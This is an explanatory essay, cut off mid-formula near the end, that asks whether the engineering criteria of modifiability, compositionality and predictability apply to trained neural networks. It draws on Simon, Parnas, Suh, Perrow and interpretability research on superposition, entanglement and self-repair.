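# What makes an engineered system controllable, modifiable and predictable, and whether the same criteria apply to learned systems

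## What separates a designed system from a trained network

Engineers can steer, repair and vouch for most of what they build because they chose its parts and their arrangement and can say what each part does. Cars, bridges and payroll programs are designed systems of this kind. SEBoK's *Engineered Systems*, an entry in the systems engineering profession's reference guide, describes such systems as purposeful and human-defined. A large neural network, such as one behind a chatbot or image generator, is also made by people, but it is a learned system, whose internal structure comes from training and is not written by anyone. Engineers developed their methods of control for designed systems, and people disagree about how far those methods apply to learned ones. Some hold that training removes the basis of engineering control, while others find trained networks unusually easy to shape.

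*Search versus design* (Flint, 2020) illustrates the difference with a sorting program. Someone who knows none of the textbook sorting methods needs a program that puts whole numbers in order and must never give a wrong answer. They can write the program in Python or train a network on examples. The task suits training about as well as any task could, because the right answer is always clear, a computer can generate unlimited examples, and the range of possible inputs is known in advance. Suppose both programs pass every test.

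Flint would still not stake lives on the network. Any set of tests contains a longest list and a largest number, and there are infinitely many lists beyond them. The same is true of the tests on the hand-written program, of course. What the hand-written program has in addition is an argument. Take the method many people use for a hand of cards: keep a sorted row, pick up the next number, and slot it in just before the first larger one. If the row was in order before the insertion, it is in order afterwards. A row of one number is in order. So the row is in order after every insertion, including the last, and no number has gone missing on the way. The length of the list appears nowhere in this argument, which therefore covers a list of a million numbers that nobody has tried. (It does assume that the language and the processor work as documented.)

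Being right on every input is a harsh standard, and few real systems have to meet it. The well-tested network would be a better choice than a tired clerk sorting by hand, as long as the lists stayed within the range covered by the tests. The example concerns the grounds for trusting a system once the lists fall outside that range.

### How training produces a network

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It takes numbers as input, so text and images must first be converted to numbers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple fixed function. The intermediate values, called activations, differ from one input to the next, while the weights stay the same once training is over. Before training, the weights are random and the output is useless.

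Training repeats a short cycle. The computer runs the network on a batch of examples, and a formula, the training objective, turns the outputs into a single number $L$ that is large when they are wrong. Calculus gives, for every weight $w$, the rate at which $L$ would change if that weight alone went up slightly. The computer then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

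$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Practical versions adjust the step separately for each weight but follow the same principle. Training repeats this cycle thousands or millions of times.

Flint's network is no longer hypothetical. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, to sort numbers. Each transformer had two attention layers, which compute, for each position in a sequence, a weighted mixture of values from other positions. Each training input was a list of 16 different whole numbers in random order, and the network had to produce them one at a time from the smallest up. At every step it assigned a probability to each possible next number, and the training objective penalised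 low probabilities for the right one. Training ran for 60,000 rounds of 4,096 new lists each, about 246 million lists in all. The networks reached 100% accuracy early in training.

When the researchers tested the networks on longer lists, some still sorted almost perfectly and others failed, although all had been trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Removing the second attention layer from each finished network either left accuracy on lists of 16 numbers at 100% or reduced it to roughly zero, so training had evidently produced two different algorithms. The networks that could handle longer lists were those that relied on both layers rather than on the first alone.

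The one-layer algorithm fails when the numbers are close together. It cannot sort a shuffled run of consecutive numbers, such as 41 to 56, even though it scored 100% on random lists of the same length. Random draws almost never produce such a run, so the score did not reflect this failure. In longer lists drawn from the same range, the numbers are usually close together.

So Flint's worry was justified, and a little understated, since some of the failures occurred within the tested length. The two-layer networks handled untried inputs, so these results don't show that learned algorithms generally fail on them. The simpler algorithm is not always worse either, since the one-layer solutions held up better on the related task of finding the smallest number in a list. But it was impossible to tell a good sorter from a bad one by the scores at the training length. Gatmiry and colleagues had to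 test longer lists and examine the networks' internals, and even with only two layers to examine, parts of their explanation remain hypotheses.

The developers of a network choose the data, the objective, the architecture (the kinds of layers and how they connect) and the rule for adjusting the weights. They do not choose the algorithm that results, though they can make a particular one more likely. The same researchers got whichever of two sorting algorithms they wanted by varying the scale of the starting weights from layer to layer, but they first had to discover that there were two.

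The training data also shape a network's internal structure in ways that nobody plans. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer network with two attention heads, which are units that work side by side within a layer, to sort ten numbers between 0 and 50. The heads split the number range between them. When the researchers filtered the training lists so that neighbouring numbers lay closer together, with an average gap of about 2.2 instead of 4.7, one head came to counteract the copying that the other did. The training objective doesn't specify whether or how the heads should divide the work.

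### Design and search

Flint's explanation starts from how people design things, which is by alternating between construction and factorization. In construction, they put materials together until something works. For example, a programmer might write one long function that fetches some data and prints it. In factorization, they reorganise the result into pieces, each with a short description that others can rely on. Flint calls a piece together with its description an abstraction layer. The description has to be simple, and accurate enough that people who act on it aren't harmed or surprised. A programmer who uses the database software Postgres, for instance, thinks in terms of rows and tables. That description leaves out most of what is in the computer's memory, but it is reliable enough that the programmer can ignore the rest.

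A healthy project alternates between construction and factorization. Too much construction leads to spaghetti code, or to a house where successive electricians have added new cable without removing the old. Too much factorization leads to elaborate plans for a problem that nobody understands yet.

Flint calls the other way to engineer something "search". It means stating a measure of success, trying a great many candidates, and keeping those that score well. Training is search in this sense, with each small change to the weights as a step of construction and computing the objective as the evaluation. Nothing in training reorganises the network into parts with descriptions, because the score does not depend on it. Flint also argues that the vast majority of programs that run are a tangle, and presumably the same is true of networks, so a process that does not aim at comprehensibility will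 end in a tangle. Even if training started from a well-organised network, the next steps would probably lead away from it.

The argument from numbers is the weaker part of the case. It would be decisive if training picked at random among all possible networks, but it does not. Search can evidently produce some order by itself. Natural selection is a search process, and it produced cells and organs; Flint grants this and attributes it to the limited information a genome can hold. In the sorting network of Urdshals and Urdshals, a measure of the network's complexity fell as the network split the number range, even without the usual technique for pushing networks towards simpler solutions.

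A designed part comes with an explanation of what it does, written by the people who designed it to work that way. Anyone who finds a part inside a trained network has to work out what it does and then check that explanation. Flint accepts that a whole network can serve as an abstraction layer. For example, a classifier takes in a photograph and returns "dog" or "cat", and other software can build on that. The difficulty is with the parts inside the network. When the US aviation regulator approves an aircraft, it relies on both test results and the manufacturer's explanation of how each subsystem works, and for a network most of that explanation is missing.

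### Grown or built

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and an early researcher of networks' inner workings, likes to say that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, quotes him in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). A video game character speaks a line because a programmer put it there. Amodei compares developers of generative AI to gardeners, who choose the species, water, light and trellis, and so roughly determine where a plant grows but not its exact shape. He concludes that developers cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour from a model's inner workings and therefore struggle to rule it out.

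The same essay adds that people understand, and sometimes control, many systems at the level of principles without knowing the details, economies among them. People who repeat the slogan often leave out this qualification. Gardeners, for example, can shape plants well by pruning them. The fact that a system was grown is a reason to doubt that anyone has a plan of its internals, but it doesn't settle how much control is possible without one.

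*AI is not software* (Manheim, 2024) argues that AI belongs to a different category from software. Programmers decide what a program should do, write instructions that do it, and write unit tests, which are small checks against cases fixed in advance. To change the program, they edit its source code. Developers of a language model start without a list of features to implement. They find out afterwards what the model can do, often with exams made for people, and they expect it to get some things wrong. If they dislike a behaviour, they train the finished model a bit further (fine-tuning) or reword its instructions, rather than going back to the training data and training algorithm, which are the nearest equivalent of source code.

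Taken literally, the title is false, since a network runs as software on an ordinary computer, and Manheim soon conceded that he had misstated the case. In a sequel, *Technologies and Terminology*, Manheim and Abram Demski adopted a reader's formulation that an AI system is software in something like the way that a human being is chemistry. A doctor who thought about patients only as chemistry would contradict no facts but would achieve little. They now argue that programming needed concepts that circuit design did not supply, such as algorithms and variables, and that trained networks also need new concepts.

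Manheim's remark about missing specifications also needs qualifying. A specification is a checkable statement of what a component or system should do. The sorting network as a whole has a complete one, which is to return the same numbers in ascending order, but there is no specification for anything inside it.

### Four properties that give engineers control

"Designed" covers several properties that can come apart, and four of them matter most for control.

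Modifiability is how easily someone can change one behaviour as intended without changing the others. For example, a mechanic can fit new brake pads to a car without altering the steering. Control depends on modifiability because a correction is of little use if it causes new faults elsewhere.

A system is compositional when facts about the whole follow from facts about the parts and how they fit together. For example, an engineer can work out a car's stopping distance from its mass, the force of its brakes and the grip of its tyres before the car is built. People can therefore check each part separately and calculate how the whole system will behave, even when it is too expensive or dangerous to test.

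Teleology means describing a part or a system by what it is for. A car's thermostat is there to keep the coolant near a certain temperature, so a thermostat stuck open is faulty, even though it still obeys the laws of physics. Controlling a system requires a standard of this kind, because without one there is no target to correct its behaviour towards.

A system is predictable to the degree that people can foresee, from its structure or from tests, how it will behave in conditions nobody has tried. A bank relies on its database to record tomorrow's payments correctly, though nobody has tested it on those payments. Control requires some predictability, because controlling a system means choosing actions for their expected effects.

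All four come in degrees, and old, badly maintained software can lose much of them. SEBoK notes that engineered systems increasingly resemble natural ones as they become more complex. In a well-known 2018 post on the forum Hacker News, oraguy, an anonymous former Oracle programmer, described working on the Oracle Database. This is one person's account, from someone glad to have left, so the figures deserve some caution. The product had close to 25 million lines of code, and its behaviour depended on thousands of flags (settings that switch pieces of behaviour on and off). Predicting what the code would do could mean working out how 20 flags interacted, sometimes over 100. A programmer would spend two weeks on that, add another flag, and send the change to 100 or 200 servers, which took 20 to 30 hours to run millions of tests. On a good day about 100 tests failed. A small new feature took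 six months to a year, sometimes two. Old, large software need not end up this way, and several people who replied to the post cited PostgreSQL as a large database with code in much better order.

Conjecture's *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance* retells the story and argues that AI development works the same way, only worse. In its account, Oracle's programmers can at least test a small piece of code by itself, whereas a network has no pieces that can be tested this way, and improving its results on one evaluation often worsens them on another. Conjecture is an AI company with an alternative to sell, AI built as software. It overstates the case a little, because Gatmiry and colleagues removed one part of a network and measured what it contributed, though only in very small networks.

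Conjecture doesn't discuss the fact that the database in the anecdote works. If oraguy is right, a huge amount of testing kept the product in service even though hardly anyone could predict its behavior from its structure, but the work was extremely slow. Oracle's programmers could also read the code during those two weeks. Another programmer had added each of the 20 flags for a reason, and with enough patience they could find out what it was.

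## How separable parts make a designed system easy to change

The 20 interacting flags in oraguy's account of the Oracle Database have $2^{20}$ possible on/off combinations, just over a million. If no flag affected what another flag did, a programmer could check each one separately, on and off, for a total of 40 cases. Much of the theory of good design is about reducing the number of cases to check by making parts more independent.

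### Two watchmakers

The best-known argument for separable parts is a parable in *The Architecture of Complexity*, by the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1962). Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, build watches of about 1,000 parts each, and customers keep phoning them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora assembles ten parts into a stable subassembly, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and builds the watch from ten of those units. When he answers the phone, he loses only his work on the current assembly, so his business prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

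The size of Hora's advantage follows from a short calculation. Let $p$ be the chance of an interruption at each step, and let an assembly need $n$ steps in a row without one. A given start succeeds with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the maker needs $(1-p)^{-n}$ starts on average. All but the last of these end in an interruption, and interruptions come once in every $1/p$ steps. The expected number of steps is therefore

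$$T = \frac{(1-p)^{-n} - 1}{p}$$

In *Planning for Interruptions* (1982), Growney derives this formula and applies it to the parable with $p = 0.01$. Tempus needs about 2,316,000 steps per watch. Hora must complete 111 assemblies (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), but each takes only 10.6 steps on average, for a total of 1,174 steps. At one step a minute, day and night, Tempus would need more than four years to finish a watch and Hora about 20 hours.

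Simon estimated that Tempus takes 4,000 times as long as Hora, about twice Growney's ratio of almost 2,000. The estimates differ because Simon took a shortcut and counted five steps for each of Hora's attempts. That is about right for attempts interrupted by a phone call, but nine out of ten attempts succeed and take all ten steps, so the average is 9.6. The difference matters little, and Simon himself warned against taking the figure seriously when he applied the parable to biological evolution.

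But separable parts save steps only if the phone interrupts the work often enough. If the chance of an interruption falls to one in 10,000 per step, the same formula gives Tempus 1,052 steps and Hora 1,111, because Hora's extra joining steps now outnumber the steps they save.

The parable is relevant to modifiability because Hora's watches are easier to repair than Tempus's. If one part of a finished watch is faulty, Hora rebuilds the subassembly that contains it, then the larger unit, and then joins the larger units again. This takes 30 steps if no phone call interrupts him. When Tempus takes out a faulty part, the whole watch falls to pieces, and he has to repeat all 1,000 steps.

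Another of Simon's examples concerns adjusting a system instead of assembling it. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average drops to 500, because the burglar can set the dials one at a time. This works only if the correct setting for each dial doesn't depend on the other dials and each dial gives its own signal. An ordinary safe meets the first condition but not the second, so it is still practically impossible to open by guessing.

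### Nearly separate parts

Few systems divide into subsystems as cleanly as Hora's watch. Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if the parts inside each subsystem affect one another strongly, while the subsystems affect one another weakly but not negligibly. He pictures a building that loses no heat to the outside. Its rooms have well-insulated walls, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle is at a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, although the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

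A made-up example shows where the two timescales come from. Two rooms each contain two cubicles separated by a partition. For every degree of difference across a partition, the temperature on each side changes by one degree per hour. The wall between the rooms touches one cubicle on each side and passes heat at a hundredth of that rate. A temperature difference within a room therefore halves about every 20 minutes, and a difference between the rooms halves about every three days. For the first few hours, anyone can work out what happens in one room while ignoring the other. After that, they need to consider the other room, but only its average temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough.

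This makes the early effects of a local change easy to predict, but the later ones are easy to misjudge. A heater in one cubicle warms the rest of the room within the hour and barely affects the room next door, so the effect seems confined to that room. Over several days, though, the heater warms the whole building, which an engineer who tested it for an afternoon would not have noticed.

Simon accepts that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny share of all conceivable systems, and Flint's argument that most programs are tangles starts from a similar observation. Yet Simon found near-decomposability widely in molecules, organisms and organisations, and he uses the watchmaker parable to explain why. Complex things built from stable subassemblies had time to evolve, and the others mostly did not. This process needs no designer, but it does need repeated interruptions that destroy unfinished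 work, as the calculation for the quiet workshop shows. Without such interruptions, the parable gives no reason to expect separate parts.

Simon also raised the possibility that the world looks hierarchical because people fail to notice or understand complex systems without a hierarchy. He thought this was at most part of the truth, and did not try to settle how large a part.

### Hiding the decisions that may change

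A designer still has to decide how to divide a system into parts. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, showed how much depends on this choice, using a program that makes an index. The program takes a list of lines, such as book titles, and lets readers look up each line under any of its words. To do this, it repeatedly moves the first word of a line to the end, so "Brakes for cars" also yields "for cars Brakes" and "cars Brakes for". It then prints every version of every line in alphabetical order.

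Parnas thought most programmers would divide the work by steps. One module reads the lines into memory, another makes the shifted versions, a third sorts them and a fourth prints them, while a controller runs the others in turn. (By a module Parnas means a piece of work that somebody is responsible for, rather than a stretch of code.) Each module is small and has a clear task. But the modules pass data through tables in memory, so the programmers all have to know exactly how those tables are laid out.

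Parnas's alternative has six modules, each of which hides a decision from the rest. Only the line-storage module depends on how the text is stored in memory. The programmer of any other module who needs the third character of the second word of line seven calls a function that returns it. The sorting module has a function that returns the entry in a given place in the alphabetical order, and programmers of other modules can't tell when the sorting took place. Parnas calls this principle information hiding. He then goes through five decisions that a programmer might well want to change later.

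| Expected change | Modules to rewrite if modules follow the steps | Modules to rewrite if modules hide decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a different input format | 1 | 1 |
| Stop keeping all the lines in memory at once | Every module | 1 (line storage) |
| Pack the characters into memory differently | Every module | 1 (line storage) |
| Store the shifted lines in full instead of an index to them | 3 | 1 (shifting) |
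| Sort gradually, as entries are needed | At least 2 | 1 (sorting) |

The table is an analysis, not an experiment. A good programmer could write the whole program in a week or two, and Parnas presents it as a stand-in for systems too large to describe in a paper. He also claims that the hiding version is easier to understand, but admits that this is his own judgement. The counts are hard to dispute because anyone can check what each module relies on.

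The changes on the list make the design look a little better than it is, because it was made for them. If somebody wanted the index to show page numbers, the input module would have to read them, line storage would have to keep them and the output module would have to print them. Parnas recommends starting a design with a list of the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, so information hiding works about as well as the designer's guesses about the future. His own guesses were imperfect. His specification of the shifting module fixed the order of the shifted lines, although no other module needed to know it. This ruled out a simpler program that would have produced the lines in alphabetical order straight away, and Parnas calls it a design error.

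### Settings and functions

Nam Suh, a mechanical engineer at MIT, arrived at a similar rule for physical products. In *Introduction to Axiomatic Design*, Suh (1996) starts by separating a product's functional requirements, which are what it has to achieve, from its design parameters, which are what someone can choose or adjust to achieve them. Whether a design is good depends on the requirements. An ordinary refrigerator door is fine if it only has to give access to the food, but poor if the refrigerator must also save energy, because cold air escapes whenever someone opens the door.

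Under Suh's independence axiom, designers should keep the functional requirements independent so that they can adjust one without disturbing the others. The axiom is a generalisation from designs that people already liked. By his own account, Suh looked for what good designs had in common and reduced the answers to two axioms, the other being to minimise what he calls information content. The arithmetic of a bathroom tap provides a better argument for independence.

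Take a tap with separate valves for hot water at 60°C and cold water at 20°C. If $h$ and $c$ are the litres per minute that come through each valve, the total flow $Q$ and the temperature $T$ are

$$Q = h + c, \qquad T = \frac{60h + 20c}{h + c}$$

With both valves at 5 litres a minute, the flow is 10 and the temperature is 40°C. Someone who wants warmer water turns the hot valve up to 6. The temperature rises to about 41.8°C, but the flow rises too, to 11. The design matrix records such effects. Each entry is the rate at which one function changes when someone changes one setting slightly, and around the starting point the entries are

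$$\begin{pmatrix} \Delta Q \\ \Delta T \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \Delta h \\ \Delta c \end{pmatrix}$$

No entry is zero, so both valves affect both functions. Suh calls such a design coupled. In an uncoupled design, all the entries off the diagonal are zero, so each setting affects only one function. An idealised single-lever mixer is uncoupled, because lifting the lever changes only the flow, and moving it sideways changes only the share of hot water and therefore the temperature.

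A decoupled design still has some interaction, but its matrix has zeros on one side of the diagonal. In an electric shower with a flow knob and a power knob, for example, the flow depends only on the flow knob, while the temperature depends on both, because the same heat has to warm more water when the flow is higher. About 7 kilowatts will heat water from 20°C to 40°C at 5 litres a minute, but only to 30°C at 10 litres a minute. The user can get any combination of flow and temperature within the shower's range by setting the flow first and then the power. *Fundamental Principles Behind Axiomatic Design*, a summary of Suh's approach, makes the same point about order and adds that coupled designs force people to go back and forth between settings and are best avoided.

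But coupling does not make the two-valve tap uncontrollable. Someone who knows the matrix can see that turning the hot valve up by 1 and the cold valve down by 1 leaves the flow at 10 and raises the temperature to 44°C. What coupling does is make this knowledge necessary. Two settings and two functions have four entries, while 1,000 of each have a million. The entries also depend on where the settings are. At a total flow of 4 litres a minute, the same small turn of the hot valve affects the temperature two and a half times as much as at 10. (Machine-learning engineers have a related worry, which they call entanglement.)

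Real taps separate flow and temperature less cleanly than textbook ones. *The Faucet Reloaded* (Foley, Puik and Cochran, 2017) describes a single-lever tap in Foley's kitchen in Iceland that should be uncoupled. Foley left the temperature setting in the middle and measured 30.5°C at low flow, 37.4°C at medium flow and 41.0°C at full flow. When the dishwasher came on, the water jumped from 37°C to nearly 51°C. The lever has one movement for each function, so the tap looks uncoupled, but the valves behind it do not keep the functions separate, particularly where the hot water arrives at about twice the pressure of the cold.

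A thermostatic mixer in the same house did much better. Set to 44°C, it averaged between 44.4°C and 44.8°C at every flow, although individual readings scattered widely at low flow. At full flow it stayed at about 44°C even when someone flushed the toilet. This mixer contains a part that reacts to the water's temperature and adjusts the mix. The hot and cold supplies still affect each other inside it, but this feedback cancels most of the effect before the water reaches the user. So a designer can make functions independent by correcting for interactions as well as by removing them.

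Foley and colleagues also point out that most people washing their hands do not care about the exact flow, as long as there is enough water. They only need to adjust the temperature, so the two-valve tap's coupling hardly matters to them.

### Modular and modifiable

The international standard for software quality, ISO/IEC 25010, lists modularity and modifiability as separate qualities under maintainability. The 2011 edition defines modularity as the degree to which a system consists of discrete components such that changing one has minimal impact on the others. It defines modifiability as the degree to which people can change a system effectively and efficiently without introducing defects or lowering its existing quality.

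Modularity describes a system's structure, while modifiability describes what happens when someone changes it. People often treat evidence of one as evidence of the other, and they are usually right to, but a system can have one without the other. The two-valve tap is coupled, yet a person with the matrix can raise the temperature without changing the flow. Parnas's division by steps has neat modules with well-defined interfaces, yet a different way of storing characters would force changes in all of them. To judge whether a system is modifiable, a person has to specify which changes they have in mind, and preferably try some.

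### When separate parts still fail together

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which resulted from the way separate parts interacted. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The control-room light for the valve showed only that it had been commanded to close, so the operators believed it was shut. A water-level reading also misled them, and they cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the reactor core melted. An engineer could have replaced the valve, the light or the gauge without changing the others, but could also have checked each one alone without foreseeing what they would do together.

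Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) sorts systems by two properties. A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled when events happen quickly and in a fixed order, with so little slack that nobody can pause the process to work out what has gone wrong. (This is narrower than the usual meaning of coupling, since it is mostly about time and slack.) A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in the exam dates can wait a few days to be fixed. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that serious accidents in such systems are bound to happen, however careful the staff are. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add interactions of their own.

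Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable is open to doubt because it is hard to test. He conceded that he placed systems on his chart by judgement and that there was no reliable way to measure their complexity or coupling. After any accident, it is easy to find that the system was complex. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that people can choose and know every part of a system without knowing all the ways the parts will interact.

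In *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity* (2002), the engineer John Doyle and the physician Marie Csete argue that advanced technology and living things both consist of modules held together by shared rules for connecting them, which they call protocols. Their simplest example is Lego, whose bricks all have the same snap fastening, so a child can take a model apart and build another from it. A scratch on the side of a brick does no harm, but slight damage to the surfaces that snap together can make it useless. The fastening is also the one thing the manufacturer can't easily change, because new bricks have to fit the old ones. Parnas's modules are likewise hard to change where they connect. Programmers can freely rewrite the inside of any module as long as they leave alone the functions through which the others use it.

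Doyle and the physicist Jean Carlson describe such systems as robust yet fragile. Their example, in *Complexity and Robustness* (2002), is the Boeing 777 airliner, which copes with turbulence, ageing materials and large variations in cargo. But microscopic changes to a few computer chips, or a software failure, could disable it, and much simpler aircraft do not have this weakness. Carlson and Doyle argue that the machinery protecting a system against expected disturbances creates new ways to fail, even when the design is careful. If they are right, describing a system as "easy to change" or "robust" is incomplete without specifying which changes or disturbances.

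### The price of separation

Separate parts can also make a system slower, heavier or more expensive. Many older cars had a body bolted onto a separate frame, so manufacturers could put different bodies on the same frame. In most modern cars the body carries the load itself, which saves weight, but designers must consider its strength whenever they change its shape.

Planning the separation also takes effort. Growney considers a job of 100 steps with a 5% chance of interruption at each step. Undivided, the job takes about 3,360 steps on average. If planning each additional part takes as much effort as a tenth of a step, the best choice is 50 parts of two steps each. If it takes as much as ten steps, the formula gives only five parts.

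Parnas's indexing program runs more slowly when its modules hide their data, because it has to call a function for every character it looks up. To avoid this, Parnas proposed that programmers write the modules separately and use a tool to merge them into efficient code before the program ran. Compilers, which translate source code into a form the computer can run, now routinely do something similar. The boundaries between modules may then be hard to find in the code that the computer runs. Parnas noted that his two ways of dividing the work could produce exactly the same running program.

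The separation that makes software easy to change has to exist in the version that people read and edit, and a tool has to connect that version to the running program. The running program itself doesn't need separable parts. A trained network usually exists only as the running version, so it has separable parts only if training happens to leave them in the weights.

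## Whether trained networks have separable parts

Engineers who maintained machine-learning systems complained about the lack of separation well before anyone could examine a large network in detail. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), describes the problem from their experience at Google. If a model uses inputs $x_1$ to $x_n$ and the distribution of $x_1$ changes, retraining may change the weights on all the other inputs. Adding or removing an input can do the same. They call this entanglement and summarize it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", a rule that also covers the learning settings and the choice of data.

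When one input to a model changes, retraining can also change how the model uses its other inputs. In a made-up example, two thermometers measure the same room with independent errors of the same typical size, and a model estimates the temperature as a weighted average of their readings. The best weights are 0.5 each. If the first thermometer wears out and its typical error doubles, the best weights become 0.2 and 0.8, so retraining changes how the model uses the second thermometer even though that thermometer hasn't changed. The new weights give better estimates, but they show that an engineer can't replace one thermometer, retrain the model and expect the rest of it to stay the same.

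Using several separate models does not always help, because improving one can make the whole system less accurate, as Sculley and colleagues warn. Suppose a system averages two models whose errors are independent and have a typical size of 1, so the average has a typical error of about 0.71. An engineer cuts one model's typical error to 0.9, but its errors now have a correlation of 0.8 with the other model's. The typical error of the average rises to 0.90.

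Their rule comes from experience rather than measurement, and "everything" is surely too strong. They also explain why the problem is hard to avoid. People use machine learning when they cannot write the desired behaviour as ordinary program logic, and without such a description it is difficult to draw a strict boundary around a component.

### Why training does not reward clean interfaces

Suppose each activation in one layer of a network stands for one recognisable thing. Multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix $M$ mixes them together, and multiplying by $M^{-1}$ at the start of the next layer undoes the mixing. The altered network gives the same output as the original for every input, so both get the same score from the training objective. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses this argument to explain why the individual coordinates of a word's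 representation need not mean anything.

Programmers have a reason to prefer Parnas's information hiding even when the running code is identical, because someone will have to change the program later. The objective used to train a network has no term for how easy the network will be to change later.

The argument does not cover the many layers that apply a nonlinear function to each neuron (a single unit with one activation) separately, because $M^{-1}$ cannot undo mixing that happens before such a function. In these layers, features (directions in activation space that correspond to something recognisable) are therefore somewhat more likely to line up with neurons.

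Other pressures can favour separate parts. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) reviews simulations in which networks evolved to be modular, either because their goals kept changing while the subtasks stayed the same or because connections were penalised. The first result may be fragile. In the original 2005 experiment, tiny networks had to recognise patterns in the left and right halves of an image, and the goal alternated between finding both and finding either. A later attempt to reproduce this mostly produced networks without separate parts, though it did not copy the original selection procedure exactly. The second result is easier to relate to engineering, since designers use fewer wires when each one costs money. Ordinary language-model training penalises large weights only slightly, if at all.

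### More features than neurons

Training can also favor overlapping parts, because a language model could benefit from far more features than it has neurons, and most of those features are rare. Elhage and colleagues use the term "superposition" for storing more features in a layer than it has dimensions.

Suppose a network has only two neurons to record whether a text mentions cricket, cheese or Peru. It can assign the topics directions at 120° to one another, with cricket at $(1, 0)$, cheese at $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and Peru at $(-0.5, -0.87)$. When a text mentions several topics, the network adds their directions. To read a topic back, it multiplies each neuron's activation by the topic's matching coordinate, adds the products, and replaces any negative result with zero.

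| Topics in the text | Activations | Readings for cricket, cheese, Peru | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cricket | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cricket and cheese | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When a text is about one topic, that topic is recovered perfectly. When it is about two, each is recovered at half strength, and a text about all three looks the same as a text about none. This unwanted effect of one feature on another is called interference.

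Whether the overlapping arrangement reduces error depends on how often topics coincide. If each topic occurs independently in one text in 100, its average squared error is about 0.00015 per text. A network that gave cricket and cheese a neuron each and ignored Peru would have an error of 0.01, over 60 times as much. If each topic occurs in half of all texts, the overlapping version has a slightly higher error, 0.56 against 0.5. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains why. The chance that one feature is present without the other is roughly proportional to how common the features are, but the network can filter out most of the interference this causes. The chance that both are present is roughly proportional to the square of how common they are, so it becomes negligible for rare features.

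Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data of this kind, and the results matched the arithmetic. Given two dimensions for five features of differing importance, a network kept only the two most important when the features were usually present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger layers have much more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

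This is a coupled design in Suh's sense, because changing one topic also changes the others. To remove cricket from the network, an engineer might set the first activation to zero, but cheese and Peru would then each read 0.75 instead of 1. Looking at single neurons doesn't separate the topics either, because the first neuron responds to all three. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

When the researchers trained a toy network on two sets of ten features, with the features in each set always occurring together, it stored the features within each set with almost no interference but let the two sets overlap. Interference therefore fell on combinations that were rare in training. This suits the training objective, but it makes the interference harder to detect, because a test made of typical inputs will contain few of those combinations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests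 that frequent or safety-critical features may need directions with less interference. A feature's frequency directly affects the training score, but its danger does not, and some safety-critical features, such as one for nerve agents, would be rare.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to large models, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. Polysemantic neurons can also have causes other than superposition. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues in which such neurons arose by accident in networks that had enough room for every feature. In such cases, adding more neurons might not separate the features.

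### Parts that fill in for one another

Removing a part of a language model often disturbs surprisingly little, although Sculley's rule suggests it should disturb everything. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) switched off single attention layers in a language model with 7 billion parameters and found that a later attention layer often made up for much of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training and would be an obvious reason for a network to have backups. Most removals also affected only a small number of later layers, which is further evidence against taking "everything" literally.

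In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) traced part of this self-repair to a mundane cause, a step near the output that rescales the activations to a standard size. If two contributions at right angles have lengths 3 and 4, their sum has length 5, and rescaling the sum to length 1 leaves the second contribution at 0.8. Removing the first raises the second to 1. They also found that the repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot from prompt to prompt, sometimes overshooting.

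Redundancy makes it harder to find out what a part does. Gatmiry and colleagues could tell their two sorting algorithms apart by removing a layer. In a larger network, if removing a part leaves the score unchanged, the part might do nothing, or another part might have taken over. Most cars also have a redundant hydraulic brake circuit, but engineers put it there and can test each circuit with the other disconnected.

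### Looking for modules in the wiring

One can also look for modules directly, as groups of neurons with strong connections inside the group and weak ones to the rest. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, had an algorithm divide networks into 12 groups and scored the division with

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{\text{weight of connections leaving group } i}{\text{weight of all connections of neurons in group } i}$$

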